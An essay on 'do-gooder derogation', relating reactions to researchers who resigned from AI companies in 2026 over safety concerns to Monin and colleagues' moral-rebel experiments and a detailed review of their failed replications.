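# Do-gooder derogation: resentment of researchers who leave AI labs on principle

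## The resignations and the reactions in question

Do-gooder derogation is social psychologists' term for putting down a person because their moral conduct makes one's own look worse. Researchers who resign from AI companies on principle seem like natural targets for it. The most widely read of these resignations came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI developers, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", by which he meant a race to build AI that surpasses human abilities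 and can produce its own successors.

Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic as the leader of its alignment science team (which tries to make AI systems do what people intend), replied "Jacob is correct here". He added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X and founded the competing AI company xAI, replied that the affair looked like a setup, and later spoke of groundwork for a psychological operation. He offered no evidence, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026), which relays Forbes's reconstruction of the exchange.

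These two replies are slightly odd given the psychology research. In experiments on do-gooder derogation, people who had gone along with a dubious task tended to dislike someone who refused it on moral grounds, while people with no part in the task admired the refuser. Hubinger stayed at the company Coxon left, so he had more reason than most to feel accused, yet he publicly agreed with Coxon. The suspicious reply came from outside the company.

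No experiment on AI company staff seems to settle whether people who stay resent those who leave on principle, or whether hostile replies come from a threatened conscience or something more ordinary, such as rivalry, politics or honest disagreement. The available evidence consists of laboratory findings about other people in other situations and a public record of who said what about the resignations. We can only infer what we reasonably can from the two together.

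### The terms

A dinner guest turns down the lamb, saying she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. She says nothing about the other guests, but the man beside her is eating lamb. If she is right, he is doing something wrong, and he may suppose that she thinks so. Psychologists call this anticipated moral reproach, the expectation that a moral person looks down on one's own conduct, whether or not they do. He could stop eating the lamb, but it is much easier to decide that she is sanctimonious or enjoys the attention, and to point out that her shoes are leather. If she had said she was allergic to lamb, he would have had no reason to look for faults in her, because her refusal would not have implied that he was doing anything wrong.

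The vegetarian is a moral rebel, meaning someone who refuses on principle to do what others in the same position have done. Both the principle and the shared position matter, because a refusal on grounds of taste implies no judgement of the others, and a refusal by someone who was never offered the lamb is easy to dismiss.

The remark about her shoes counts as do-gooder derogation only if the threat to the man's self-image caused it. If he has thought about animal ethics for years, believes she is mistaken and tells her so, he might use equally sharp words without derogating her in the psychologists' sense. A guest could also concede every point about animals and still find her insufferable. Both complications apply to the AI cases, where almost all the evidence consists of short public posts.

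A principled leaver here is a researcher who resigns from an AI company and gives a moral or safety objection as the reason. The definition uses the stated reason because outsiders can't check the real one. A stayer is someone who did similar work alongside the leaver and kept the job. If the comparison with the dinner holds, the leaver corresponds to the vegetarian and the stayer to the meat eater.

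### Who left, and what they said

The employers are frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, and others include xAI and Meta. Although they are called labs, they are very large businesses. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

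Five resignations come up again and again in this discussion.

| Date | Person | Employer | Role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Vice president and engineering fellow; pioneer of neural networks | To speak freely about the risks of AI |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment | Safety had taken second place to products |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of the Safeguards Research team | A world "in peril" from several crises at once |
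| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Researcher | The company's advertising plans and the potential to manipulate ChatGPT users |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, previously OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | Both companies are racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI |

These people objected to different things, which affects how much reproach a colleague could read into each exit. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Hinton as having left specifically so that he could talk about risk, but he said at the time that Google had acted responsibly, so his colleagues there had little to feel stung by. Leike did criticise his employer, but his complaint about the order of its priorities implicated its leadership more than its engineers. Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about one commercial decision on advertising,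 so an OpenAI researcher who had nothing to do with advertising could read it without taking it personally.

Sharma fits the definition of a principled leaver only loosely. The letter he posted on X on 9 February 2026 gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out. The closest he came to criticism was writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also said that he was proud of his work at the company, and the dangers he had in mind included bioterrorism as well as AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

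Coxon's objection was by far the broadest. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, and he urged other researchers to reconsider their own work and use "this moment to call for different conditions", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He did not accuse his colleagues at Anthropic of bad faith. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays in Greek. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human abilities without government action or a coordinated slowdown. This criticism is gentler than an accusation of dishonesty but in one respect harder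 to escape, because Anthropic's good intentions do not answer it.

Coxon spent three years on pretraining, which Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes as feeding models enormous datasets to raise their raw capability. During pretraining, a language model mostly practises predicting the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, which gives it broad knowledge and skill. Later stages of training shape how it behaves. Leike and Sharma had worked on making AI safer, whereas Coxon had worked on making it more powerful and quit because he considered that work dangerous.

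The stayers closest to him are therefore the people who still do pretraining at Anthropic. Hubinger is a stayer in a weaker sense. So is Samuel Marks, the other current employee Nolan quotes in support of Coxon, because he leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. People who work on safety at an AI company can tell themselves that their work reduces the danger, and a warning about the danger may even make that work look more important.

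Leaving also costs money, because AI companies pay staff partly in equity that employees forfeit if they quit too early. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

Many people leave these companies without protesting. Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, announced his departure on 2 September 2026, six days before Coxon, and wrote that the company had been great to him. He moved to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates whether AI systems can cause harm. Benton then called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg lists him beside Marks as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had already announced that he was leaving, and he did not leave on principle. Counting his support as that of someone who stayed would inflate the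 evidence that colleagues approved.

Others are hard to classify because they said so little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in the same month as Leike after disputes about safety, but he expressed confidence in the company in his farewell message. In the week of Sharma's letter, two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other. Entrepreneur includes them in a wave of departures over safety and ethics but reports no objection from either man. Someone may well leave quietly for strong moral reasons, but colleagues who never hear those reasons have nothing to resent.

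### Four audiences

The experiments divide people into actors, who have done the questionable task before judging the rebel, and observers, who have not. The theory predicts that the two groups will judge the same rebel differently. The rebel's refusal shows actors that they could have refused too. That undercuts the usual excuses (everyone does it, there was no alternative) and leads them to suspect that the rebel disapproves of those who went along. Most people want to think of themselves as decent, so actors find this unpleasant, and disparaging the rebel is a quick way to relieve the discomfort. Observers see the same refusal and hear the same reasons, but they have no conduct of their own to defend, so they can admire the rebel's courage.

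If this holds for resignations, people further from the leaver's former job should be less hostile. Four audiences differ in how close they are to that job.

If do-gooder derogation happens anywhere in the AI industry, it should happen among the colleagues who stayed, because they did the work and could also have left. Their public comments point the other way, at least on the surface. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that he respected Coxon's decision to abstain from building models that could pose risks on a planetary scale, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026). His reply is in one way stronger evidence than Hubinger's, because Thomas spoke about the choice to quit, while Hubinger endorsed a claim about AI.

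Employees who stay may also have objections. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support a mechanism for deliberately pacing AI development. Many of those who stayed could thus say that they had objected too, from inside. This group also includes Coxon's former colleagues at OpenAI, although OpenAI now competes with the company he resigned from.

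People at rival firms build the same kind of system, so a general charge against the industry covers them too. But they never worked beside the leaver, and his exit reflects less on them personally. They also have a commercial interest in how the story goes. A safety scandal at Anthropic might help a competitor, while the regulation Coxon wants would probably bind all of them. A rival executive therefore has reasons to attack a leaver that don't involve guilt, which makes such hostility very hard to interpret. Musk is a good example. Ámbito's *Elon Musk criticó las declaraciones del exinvestigador de Anthropic* quotes Coxon reminding him that he has often spoken of the dangers of advanced AI and of feeling obliged to take part in the AI race. That puts Musk close to the position of an actor, but he is also a competitor and the owner of the platform.

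Commentators are journalists, investors, political figures, and executives in other industries who respond in public but don't build frontier models. The theory treats them as observers and predicts that they will admire the rebel or at least not mind him, but several minded a good deal. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic Games, said that the posts and the reactions to them looked choreographed. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman shared, with the single word "Interesting", a post claiming that the resignation might be the start of a well-funded public relations campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. These are motive attacks, which question someone's reasons for speaking (vanity, money, politics) without answering what they say.

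The theory predicts that people who feel threatened will attack the resigner's motives, but it does not easily explain why so many of these attacks came from people who had not helped build frontier models. Some commentators did respond to what Coxon said. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. That is ordinary criticism, which a reader who fully admired Coxon could also make.

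The general public is the group furthest from the leavers' position. Most people have never worked at an AI company and could not have resigned from one, so the theory predicts that they will judge a principled leaver on his merits, and probably kindly. Coxon's resignation certainly got their attention. Forlini reported that his post had over 150 million views two days after it appeared. Lichtenberg puts Leike's comparable 2024 post at 6.1 million and Sharma's letter at roughly one million in its first 48 hours. Fortune says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article, so the older figures deserve a little caution, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they were well off. View counts, however, don't distinguish readers who admire Coxon from those who think he is a fraud or who scrolled past.

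## The experiments that found resentment of moral rebels

The idea that researchers who stay at a lab will resent a colleague whom outsiders admire for leaving goes back to four laboratory experiments in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008). Participants rated a person who had supposedly taken part in the same study. In some versions he had done a questionable task as asked, and in others he had refused on principle, which made him a moral rebel. Because the researchers had invented him, they could show everyone the same refusal and vary what the participants themselves had done beforehand.

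Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper, gives these results:

| Study | Questionable task | People analysed | Actors' preference for the obedient person | Observers' preference for the rebel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech against one's own views | 60 | 1.19 (p = .02) | 0.72 (p = .03) |
| 2 | Burglary line-up | 49 | 0.71 (p = .10) | 0.53 (p = .21) |
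| 3 | Burglary line-up, men only | 117 | 0.61 (p = .02) | 0.27 (p = .33) |
| 4 | Burglary line-up, with a self-affirmation exercise for some | 67 | 0.96 (p = .001) | No observers |

The last two columns show effect sizes, which measure the gap between two average ratings relative to the spread of individual ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that big if there were no real difference, and psychologists conventionally treat values below .05 as significant.

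### A speech against one's own views

In Study 1, Monin and colleagues used an established method called induced compliance. An experimenter asks people to argue for something they don't believe, without forcing them, and they agree. They then feel uncomfortable because they spoke against their own opinion when they could have said no. Psychologists call this kind of discomfort cognitive dissonance.

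Only the actors made a speech of this kind before rating the other person. Seventy people took part. The researchers dropped ten who had become suspicious, which left about 15 for each combination of role (actor or observer) and person rated (rebel or obedient).

Observers gave the rebel an average of 0.90 and the obedient person 0.07, on ratings that ran through zero. Actors gave the obedient person 0.59 and the rebel −0.50. (Replication Index prints the last number without its minus sign, but a gap of only 0.09 could not produce an effect size of 1.19.)

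Both groups judged the same refusal, but they ranked the rebel and the obedient person in opposite orders. A bad argument or an irritating manner can't by itself explain why only the actors ranked the rebel lower, so their own part in the task must have made some difference. A statistical test clearly showed that people's preference between the two depended on their role, which researchers call an interaction. But in a group of only fifteen people, one or two strong opinions can shift the average a good deal.

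### The burglary line-up

In Study 2, Monin and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when the questionable act involves racism. Participants imagined they were detectives investigating a burglary and chose the most likely of three suspects. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), a statistics exercise based on a later replication, describes two white suspects and a third, Steven Jones, a black man with a criminal record and no alibi. The researchers had written the descriptions to make him look like the most likely burglar.

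Participants could easily pick Jones without a second thought, since detectives should go by the evidence and it pointed at him. They then saw the response of another supposed participant, who was either an obedient person who had also picked Jones or a rebel who had refused to choose. The rebel wrote that "this task is obviously biased" and that it was offensive to make a black man the obvious suspect. Participants who had picked Jones then had to consider that they might have done something racist. Observers read the same response before they had accused anyone.

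Actors gave the obedient person an average of 0.50 and the rebel −0.67, while observers gave the obedient person 0.12 and the rebel 0.98. After exclusions (of people who had picked a white suspect, for example), 49 of the original 56 participants remained, or about 12 for each average. Neither gap was significant on its own, but the interaction was (p = .04). This can happen because the interaction test adds together two gaps that point in opposite directions.

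Study 2 therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that having accused Jones changed how people compared the rebel with the obedient person. It is weak evidence that actors disliked the rebel and weaker evidence that observers admired him. Monin and colleagues claimed only that observers did not dislike him.

### Why a refusal stings

A year earlier, Monin (2007) had set out in *Holier than me* why other people's good conduct can be unpleasant to witness. Often it is pleasant, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt uses the word "elevation" for the warm feeling people get from seeing unexpected kindness or courage, which can make them want to do good themselves. Monin thought people could also respond less warmly, and he described several threats that could spoil the pleasant response.

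The simplest threat is moral inferiority. Someone has behaved better than you by a standard you both accept. Most people care more about being decent than about being clever, so this comparison tends to hurt more than one of intelligence.

Moral confusion is doubt about whether what you did was acceptable. Another person's refusal can raise that doubt, and it can also reveal an option you had not considered. Participants in the line-up study had to say which suspect was most likely to be guilty, and many may have felt that their only choice was which name to give. The rebel's response showed that a person could also decline to name anyone. After reading it, participants would find it harder to believe that the task had left them no choice.

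Monin suspected that anticipated moral reproach might matter most. A sports fan can criticise a star athlete without being able to play as well, but moral criticism normally implies that the critic behaves at least as well as the person criticised. So people who imagine that a rebel is judging them also imagine that he thinks he is better than they are, and they can resent him as conceited when he has only refused to take part.

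Reproach can annoy people even if they reject the rebel's principle. Monin's example is the owner of a large SUV who doesn't consider fuel consumption a moral issue but still resents the sanctimony he perceives in hybrid drivers. He doesn't feel inferior to them or doubt his choice of car. Anticipated reproach is therefore the broadest of Monin's explanations. It is also the easiest to misuse, because one can describe almost any irritation with a principled person as a reaction to imagined judgement.

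According to this explanation, a participant who picked Jones feels judged when he reads the refusal. He can't take back his choice, but he can decide that he wouldn't want to know the refuser.

This explanation depends on the audience having taken part. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish moral objection from whistleblowing in the workplace. A whistleblower typically tells people about clearly unethical conduct they didn't know of, while a moral objector complains about something less blatant to people who are often complicit in it. The objector's audience is therefore more likely to have reason to feel accused.

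How people put the rebel down may depend on which of his qualities they can plausibly attack. If his motives look doubtful, they can accuse him of posturing, which Monin calls suspicion and which closely resembles a motive attack. If his good intentions are obvious, they can treat him as a naive idealist who doesn't understand the real world. Monin thought that both responses would be difficult against rebels who take a principled stand, because their morality and strength are hard to question, and that people would simply dislike them instead. The rebel experiments therefore focused on liking. They don't test whether threatened people are quicker to question a rebel's motives, although the theory predicts that they sometimes will be.

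### Expecting the rebel to dislike you

In Study 3 Monin and colleagues tried to measure the imagined judgement. They repeated the line-up with 132 men, telling them they were rating a white man. Actors gave the obedient man an average of 1.63 and the rebel 0.53. They clearly preferred the obedient man, but their average rating of the rebel was still positive, which is milder than the word "resentment" suggests. Their ratings of the rebel also varied about twice as much as their ratings of the obedient man, probably because some actors thought well of the rebel while others disliked him strongly.

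Observers again slightly favoured the rebel, but the difference was so small that it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that observers actively prefer rebels therefore comes mostly from the speech experiment.

The comparison in Study 3 is also flawed because the researchers filtered the actors but not the observers. They excluded 13 men for picking a white suspect, and these must have been actors, since the observers in Study 3 no longer did the task. Excluding them makes sense, because they had not accused Jones and so the rebel's response did not implicate them. But observers who would also have avoided accusing Jones stayed in the sample. If such men tend to sympathise with the rebel, removing them from only one group would make actors look more hostile than observers even if the task had no effect. Thirteen men out of 132 probably don't account for the whole difference, but they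 could account for some of it. In Study 2 the observers did the task after giving their ratings. Replication Index says this step served no purpose, but it would have allowed the researchers to filter both groups in the same way.

After rating the other man, participants answered questions about how they thought he would regard them. Actors liked the rebel less than observers did, and Monin and colleagues report that the expectation of rejection mediated this difference. A mediation analysis checks whether actors were also more likely to expect the rebel to reject them, and whether people who expected rejection liked him less. If both are true, and the difference between actors and observers shrinks when people with similar expectations are compared, the expectation of rejection may explain why people who had done the task liked the rebel less.

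The theory predicts this, but it could have other explanations. The researchers randomly assigned who did the task first, so apart from the problem with exclusions they can say that doing it caused the difference in liking, but they didn't randomly assign who expected rejection. The participants also rated the rebel before they answered the questions about the rebel's opinion of them. A participant who has just indicated that he wouldn't want the rebel as a friend will naturally guess that the feeling is mutual. The dislike would then have produced the expectation, the reverse of what the theory claims.

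The questions also did not measure part of the theory. Minson and Monin (2011) acknowledged in *Do-Gooder Derogation* that the rebel experiments had not measured anticipated moral reproach. Participants had said whether they thought the rebel would like them, but people can expect a stranger to dislike them without expecting him to think they are immoral.

### Writing about one's own good qualities

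If people resent moral rebels because the rebels threaten their view of themselves, strengthening that view beforehand should reduce the resentment. Monin and colleagues tested this with self-affirmation in Study 4. All participants were in the actor role. After choosing a suspect, some spent eight minutes writing about a recent experience in which they had shown a quality or value that mattered to them and had felt good about themselves. The others described what they had eaten in the past two days.

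All the participants who had written about their values then read the rebel's refusal. Those who had written about food read either the refusal or the obedient response. According to Reinhart, the researchers measured liking by asking participants how much they would like to work on a project with the other person, how much they would like him as a friend and how much they respected him. They averaged the three answers.

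Participants who had written about food liked the rebel much less than the obedient person, and this gap was the largest in any of the line-up experiments. Participants who had written about their own values did not show this dislike. They liked the rebel far more than the food group did, with an effect size of 1.30.

This is better evidence about cause than the mediation result, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the outcome change. Participants did not choose which essay to write, so the essay presumably made the difference, but it is less clear how. Recalling a proud moment might put people in a generous mood, in which they would rate anybody more highly. They would then have liked the obedient person more too, and the gap between him and the rebel might have stayed just as wide. A fourth group that wrote about their values and then rated the obedient person would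 have settled this, but the study did not include one.

The result also doesn't show which of Monin's threats the essay relieved. Remembering a good deed could make it easier to bear that someone else behaved better, or it could make a stranger's opinion matter less. It might also make people readier to admit that they had made a mistake.

Monin mentions further evidence that fits the theory. The difference between actors and observers was largest among people who habitually compare their abilities with other people's, and among those who said morality was important to their sense of who they are. A threat to moral self-image should bother these people most. But they had these traits before the experiment, and they may well have differed from other participants in other ways. The larger problem is that two later attempts to replicate the research failed, according to the replication atlas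 that includes FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*.

### Rival explanations

Actors might dislike a rebel for reasons other than a threat to their self-image, and two follow-up studies from the same line of research addressed the most obvious ones.

One explanation is self-presentation, or managing how one looks to others. The researchers know that the participant accused Jones, so if he now praises the rebel, he more or less admits to them that he did something wrong. He might therefore give the rebel low marks to protect his reputation with them, while privately admiring him and perhaps feeling no guilt.

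Anchoring is a subtler possible explanation. Actors first see the line-up as a harmless puzzle, so when the rebel calls it racist, the charge seems overblown. Observers come to the puzzle and the accusation more or less together, so they have no settled first impression. This explanation does not depend on guilt, because the actors sincerely think the rebel is overreacting. It is a serious alternative because it predicts the same reversal that Monin and colleagues found. In all their comparisons between actors and observers, the actors had already done the task when they learned of the refusal.

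The first follow-up study reportedly ruled out both explanations. The second separated a rebel's principled stance from the rebellion itself, and both seemed to contribute to the dislike. This supports the theory only in part, because it suggests that people react against the refusal to go along as well as the moral claim. Someone who won't cooperate can be annoying whatever his reasons, because he disrupts what everyone else is doing, and that annoyance isn't do-gooder derogation in the strict sense.

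### Meat-eaters and vegetarians

Minson and Monin studied vegetarians, a real group whose members often refuse something on principle, instead of invented rebels. They gave two reasons. First, critics could dismiss the invented rebel as a type rarely found outside the laboratory. Second, participants in the earlier experiments had just done something that may have felt bad in itself, so it was unclear whether the rebel caused their discomfort or only brought it back. Most meat-eaters have eaten meat since childhood with few qualms, so if they bristle at vegetarians, discomfort left over from eating meat is a less likely cause.

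In their first study, 47 students who ate meat rated people's morality on a scale from −3 to +3. Their average rating was 0.53 for most vegetarians, 0.21 for most non-vegetarians and 1.60 for themselves. But they expected vegetarians to give other vegetarians 2.02 and non-vegetarians −0.87, about nine times the gap between the two groups in the students' own ratings.

The students then wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians, and independent judges rated how positive or negative each word was. Minson and Monin found that 47 percent of the students listed at least one negative word, most often about character, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" and "annoying". Only 4 percent listed a negative word about physical weakness. The others gave only neutral or positive words, including "healthy", "kind" and "brave". The more strongly students expected vegetarians to feel superior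 to non-vegetarians, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

The correlation is substantial, but part of it may be circular. Calling vegetarians "preachy" or "judgmental" is close to saying that they look down on other people, so some participants may have expressed the same belief twice, once as a number and once as a word. People who already found vegetarians tiresome might also have assumed that vegetarians thought badly of them. The 47 percent figure may be too high, because participants chose their words just after answering questions about how vegetarians would judge them, and those questions could have made them feel more negative about vegetarians.

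The second study tested this effect of question order. Minson and Monin asked 255 meat-eating students to rate vegetarians on pairs of opposites such as kind or mean and humble or conceited. They randomly assigned each student to answer four other questions either before or after the ratings. These questions were about the student's own morality and that of non-vegetarians, including how vegetarians would see them. Neither version contained any new information about vegetarians.

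Students who had first imagined the judgement rated vegetarians less favourably. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant a worse opinion, they averaged 3.79, against 3.62 for the others. The difference is about a third of the typical spread between people, a noticeable but modest effect. Both averages were slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint. Minson and Monin described the overall attitude towards principled people as "puzzling ambivalence". Earlier surveys that Monin summarises had found something similar, with meat-eaters rating vegetarians as good but weak.

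This is the most direct evidence that thinking about moral reproach lowers people's opinion of those they expect it from. It does not show that a vegetarian gets worse treatment than anyone else would, because participants did not rate meat-eaters on the same scales. There was also no group of observers who had never faced the choice themselves, and such people would be hard to find because nearly everyone has eaten meat.

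Minson and Monin surveyed another 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians, and found that vegetarians looked down on meat-eaters a little, but much less than the meat-eaters expected. The meat-eaters thought vegetarians would rate their morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual ratings averaged −0.33.

The second study also produced a result that Minson and Monin had not predicted. At the end, everyone answered questions about whether eating meat was acceptable. Within each group, the students who had been harsher on vegetarians defended meat more strongly. But the harsher group, which had thought about the judgement before rating vegetarians, supported eating meat slightly less (4.92) than the group that thought about the judgement just before the questions on meat (5.15). A separate group of 37 students who had not thought about the judgement at all averaged 4.85.

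Minson and Monin tentatively suggest that imagined reproach makes people want to defend themselves, and that criticising the vegetarians satisfies this need. Those who had no chance to criticise them defended meat instead. If this explanation is right, people who have just criticised a moral rebel may be a little more open to what he says than people who have had to keep their irritation to themselves. But the difference between the two main groups was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

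## How well the finding has held up

FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists the two failed replications of Monin and colleagues in its atlas. One is by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), and the other is a student project that Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) included in their analysis, *Eleven years of student replication projects*.

The atlas lists only a verdict for each attempt, without sample sizes or effect sizes, which makes the evidence look worse than it is. In the Open Science Collaboration's attempt, participants preferred the obedient person to the rebel, but by only about half as much as in the original study. There is also a fair chance that the atlas's two entries describe the same experiment.

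### The Open Science Collaboration's attempt

The Open Science Collaboration was a large group of researchers who tried to repeat 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Slightly over 60 percent of the results that were originally statistically significant were not significant when repeated. The project's sampling plan favoured the last study in each article, which for Monin and colleagues was Study 4, the burglary line-up with the self-affirmation exercise. Taylor Holubar, who like Monin was at Stanford University, ran the replication.

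Like the original Study 4, the replication had no observers, so Holubar could test whether people who went along with the task liked the rebel less, and whether self-affirmation removed that dislike, but not whether uninvolved people see the rebel differently.

The figures below come from Replication Index, Reinhart, and Bressan's *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (2019). The replication's effect size was calculated from the reported test result.

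| | Original Study 4 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Undergraduates in a laboratory | Paid online workers |
| People analysed | 67 | 75 |
| Group sizes (obedient, rebel, rebel after self-affirmation) | 19, 29, 19 | 20, 28, 27 |
| Test across all three groups | p = .0001 | p = .147 |
| Preference for the obedient person over the rebel | 0.96 (p = .001) | About 0.5 (p = .097) |
| Median length of the self-affirmation essay | 112 words | 29 words |
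| The person being rated | A fellow student of the same age | Someone with a median age difference of 15 years |

The Open Science Collaboration counted the replication as a failure because the test across all three groups was not significant. But the obedient person averaged 0.98 and the rebel 0.27. That gap is in the predicted direction and about as large as the gaps in Studies 2 and 3 (0.71 and 0.61).

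With so few people, the estimated effect size of 0.5 is very imprecise. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. The replication is therefore consistent with no effect and also with one as large as the 0.96 that Monin and colleagues reported.

A larger sample would have helped. Holubar estimated that 18 people per group would give 95 percent power, meaning a 95 percent chance of detecting a real effect. That estimate assumed that the true effect was as large as in Study 4, which had the biggest gap of the three line-up experiments. Small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects, because chance has usually inflated their results. If the true gap was 0.61, as in Study 3, groups of 20 and 28 would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

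Replication Index makes the same criticism and suggests that 50 people per group would give 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.4. By the standard formula, 50 per group gives only about 50 percent power for an effect of that size, and 80 percent power takes about 100 per group. A second replication with 50 per group could therefore easily fail too, even if people really do resent rebels.

### What changed when the experiment went online

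Monin replied that the replicators had not consulted him and that he had never approved the design, although he and Holubar were at the same university. He objected to their description of their methods as "virtually identical to the original", because a short online question had replaced the eight-minute essay written on paper.

Bressan, a psychologist at the University of Padua, sides with Monin. She argues that the exercise was supposed to be a long, thoughtful essay that left people feeling good and worthy, and that most participants probably rushed it, since the median response was 29 words. She also thinks the rebel's age mattered. Monin and colleagues were studying how people react to their peers, and a stranger 15 years older or younger is hardly a peer. Such a stranger may be less threatening when he refuses and less reassuring when he obeys. Participants in the replication liked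 the supposed peer less overall, which fits her argument.

A rushed essay could explain why self-affirmation did not help, but not why the gap between the obedient person and the rebel was only half as large as before, because only one group wrote the essay. The age difference could explain the smaller gap because it affected all three groups.

Neither objection shows that the original result would have reappeared under better conditions. Bressan concedes this and says that Monin could not have proved it from the data. She also has a personal interest, because the Open Science Collaboration failed to replicate one of her own studies, which most of her article defends. But she is clearly right that the replication tested a weaker version of the self-affirmation exercise.

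The replication also excluded a larger share of its participants. Holubar recruited 117 people and analysed 75, excluding more than a third, while the original excluded 12 of 79. Some exclusions are necessary, but the more people researchers exclude, the harder it is to say whom the result describes.

The theory also requires that participants feel at least slightly bad about what they did. Someone who agrees with the rebel that the line-up is biased may feel accused, but someone who thinks detectives should follow the evidence may find the rebel silly and forget about him. We can't assume that online workers of various ages felt the same unease as undergraduates several years earlier. If they felt none, the experiment tested how people react to an odd stranger, which the theory doesn't cover.

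Holubar's public data could help show whether the rebel's refusal made people uneasy. According to Reinhart's description of the file, participants said how happy they were with their choice of suspect after seeing the other person's response, and rated their own morality. If the refusal made people uneasy, those who read it should be less happy with their choice than those who read the obedient response. Neither Replication Index nor Bressan reports this comparison. Happiness with one's choice is only a rough measure of guilt, however, since a participant who felt guilty could defend himself by insisting that he was happy.

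### The student project

Boyce and colleagues analysed 176 replications that graduate students carried out for a Stanford methods course between 2011 and 2022. Each student had ten weeks and a limited budget, and nearly all of them recruited participants online. The article describes overall patterns rather than individual projects, so it doesn't report which of the four moral rebel experiments the student repeated, how many people took part or how large the effect was. FORRT's atlas adds only the project's success rating, which was 0, the lowest possible.

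This may well have been Holubar's experiment, since Boyce and colleagues mention that the Open Science Collaboration's set included four of the class projects, and Holubar was at the university where the course took place. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the two experiments are the same, the atlas has counted one failure twice.

Even if the student ran a separate experiment, its failure says little about moral rebels in particular. The average success rating across all 176 projects was only 49 percent, and the ratings were lower for some kinds of study than for others:

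- Social psychology studies averaged 36 percent, and cognitive psychology studies 58 percent.
- Studies that put different people in each condition averaged 36 percent, and studies in which the same people went through several conditions averaged 65 percent.
- Studies with a single scenario per condition averaged 36 percent, and those with several averaged 59 percent.
- Studies that moved from a laboratory to the internet also succeeded less often.

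An online version of the line-up experiment would have all of these unfavourable features, so someone who knew only its design would have expected it to fail. This doesn't vindicate the original, since studies with such designs may fail to replicate more often partly because more of their published findings are false. Boyce and colleagues don't treat their failed replications as proof that the original findings were false, and say that in many cases, perhaps most, they don't know why the results failed to replicate.

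Among the studies whose effects they could compare, the median effect fell from 0.61 in the original to 0.28 in the replication. The drop from 0.96 in the original Study 4 to about 0.5 in Holubar's replication is therefore quite ordinary for psychology. Holubar's result suggests that if people do resent moral rebels, they probably resent them about half as much as Study 4 implied.

### Suspicions about the original results

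Replication Index also suggests that the original results are too consistent. P-values vary widely by chance when researchers repeat an experiment. When several fall just below .05, one explanation is that the researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result, or left out studies that didn't.

Replication Index checks whether the p-values are suspiciously similar by converting them to a scale on which chance alone should produce a variance of about 1, then looking for a much lower variance. In Study 1, the two main comparisons gave p-values of .03 and .02. Results that close together would occur by chance about one time in eight, which Replication Index describes as weak evidence. It reports lower probabilities of .033 for the four comparisons in Studies 1 and 2 and .049 for the six in Studies 1 to 3, which would be more damaging.

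The last two probabilities seem to be miscalculated. The standard test multiplies the variance by one less than the number of results before looking up the probability, and the published figures appear to omit this step. With the variances that Replication Index gives (0.39 and 0.35), the standard test produces probabilities of about .24 and .12. The p-values are a little more alike than one would expect, but chance could easily explain that.

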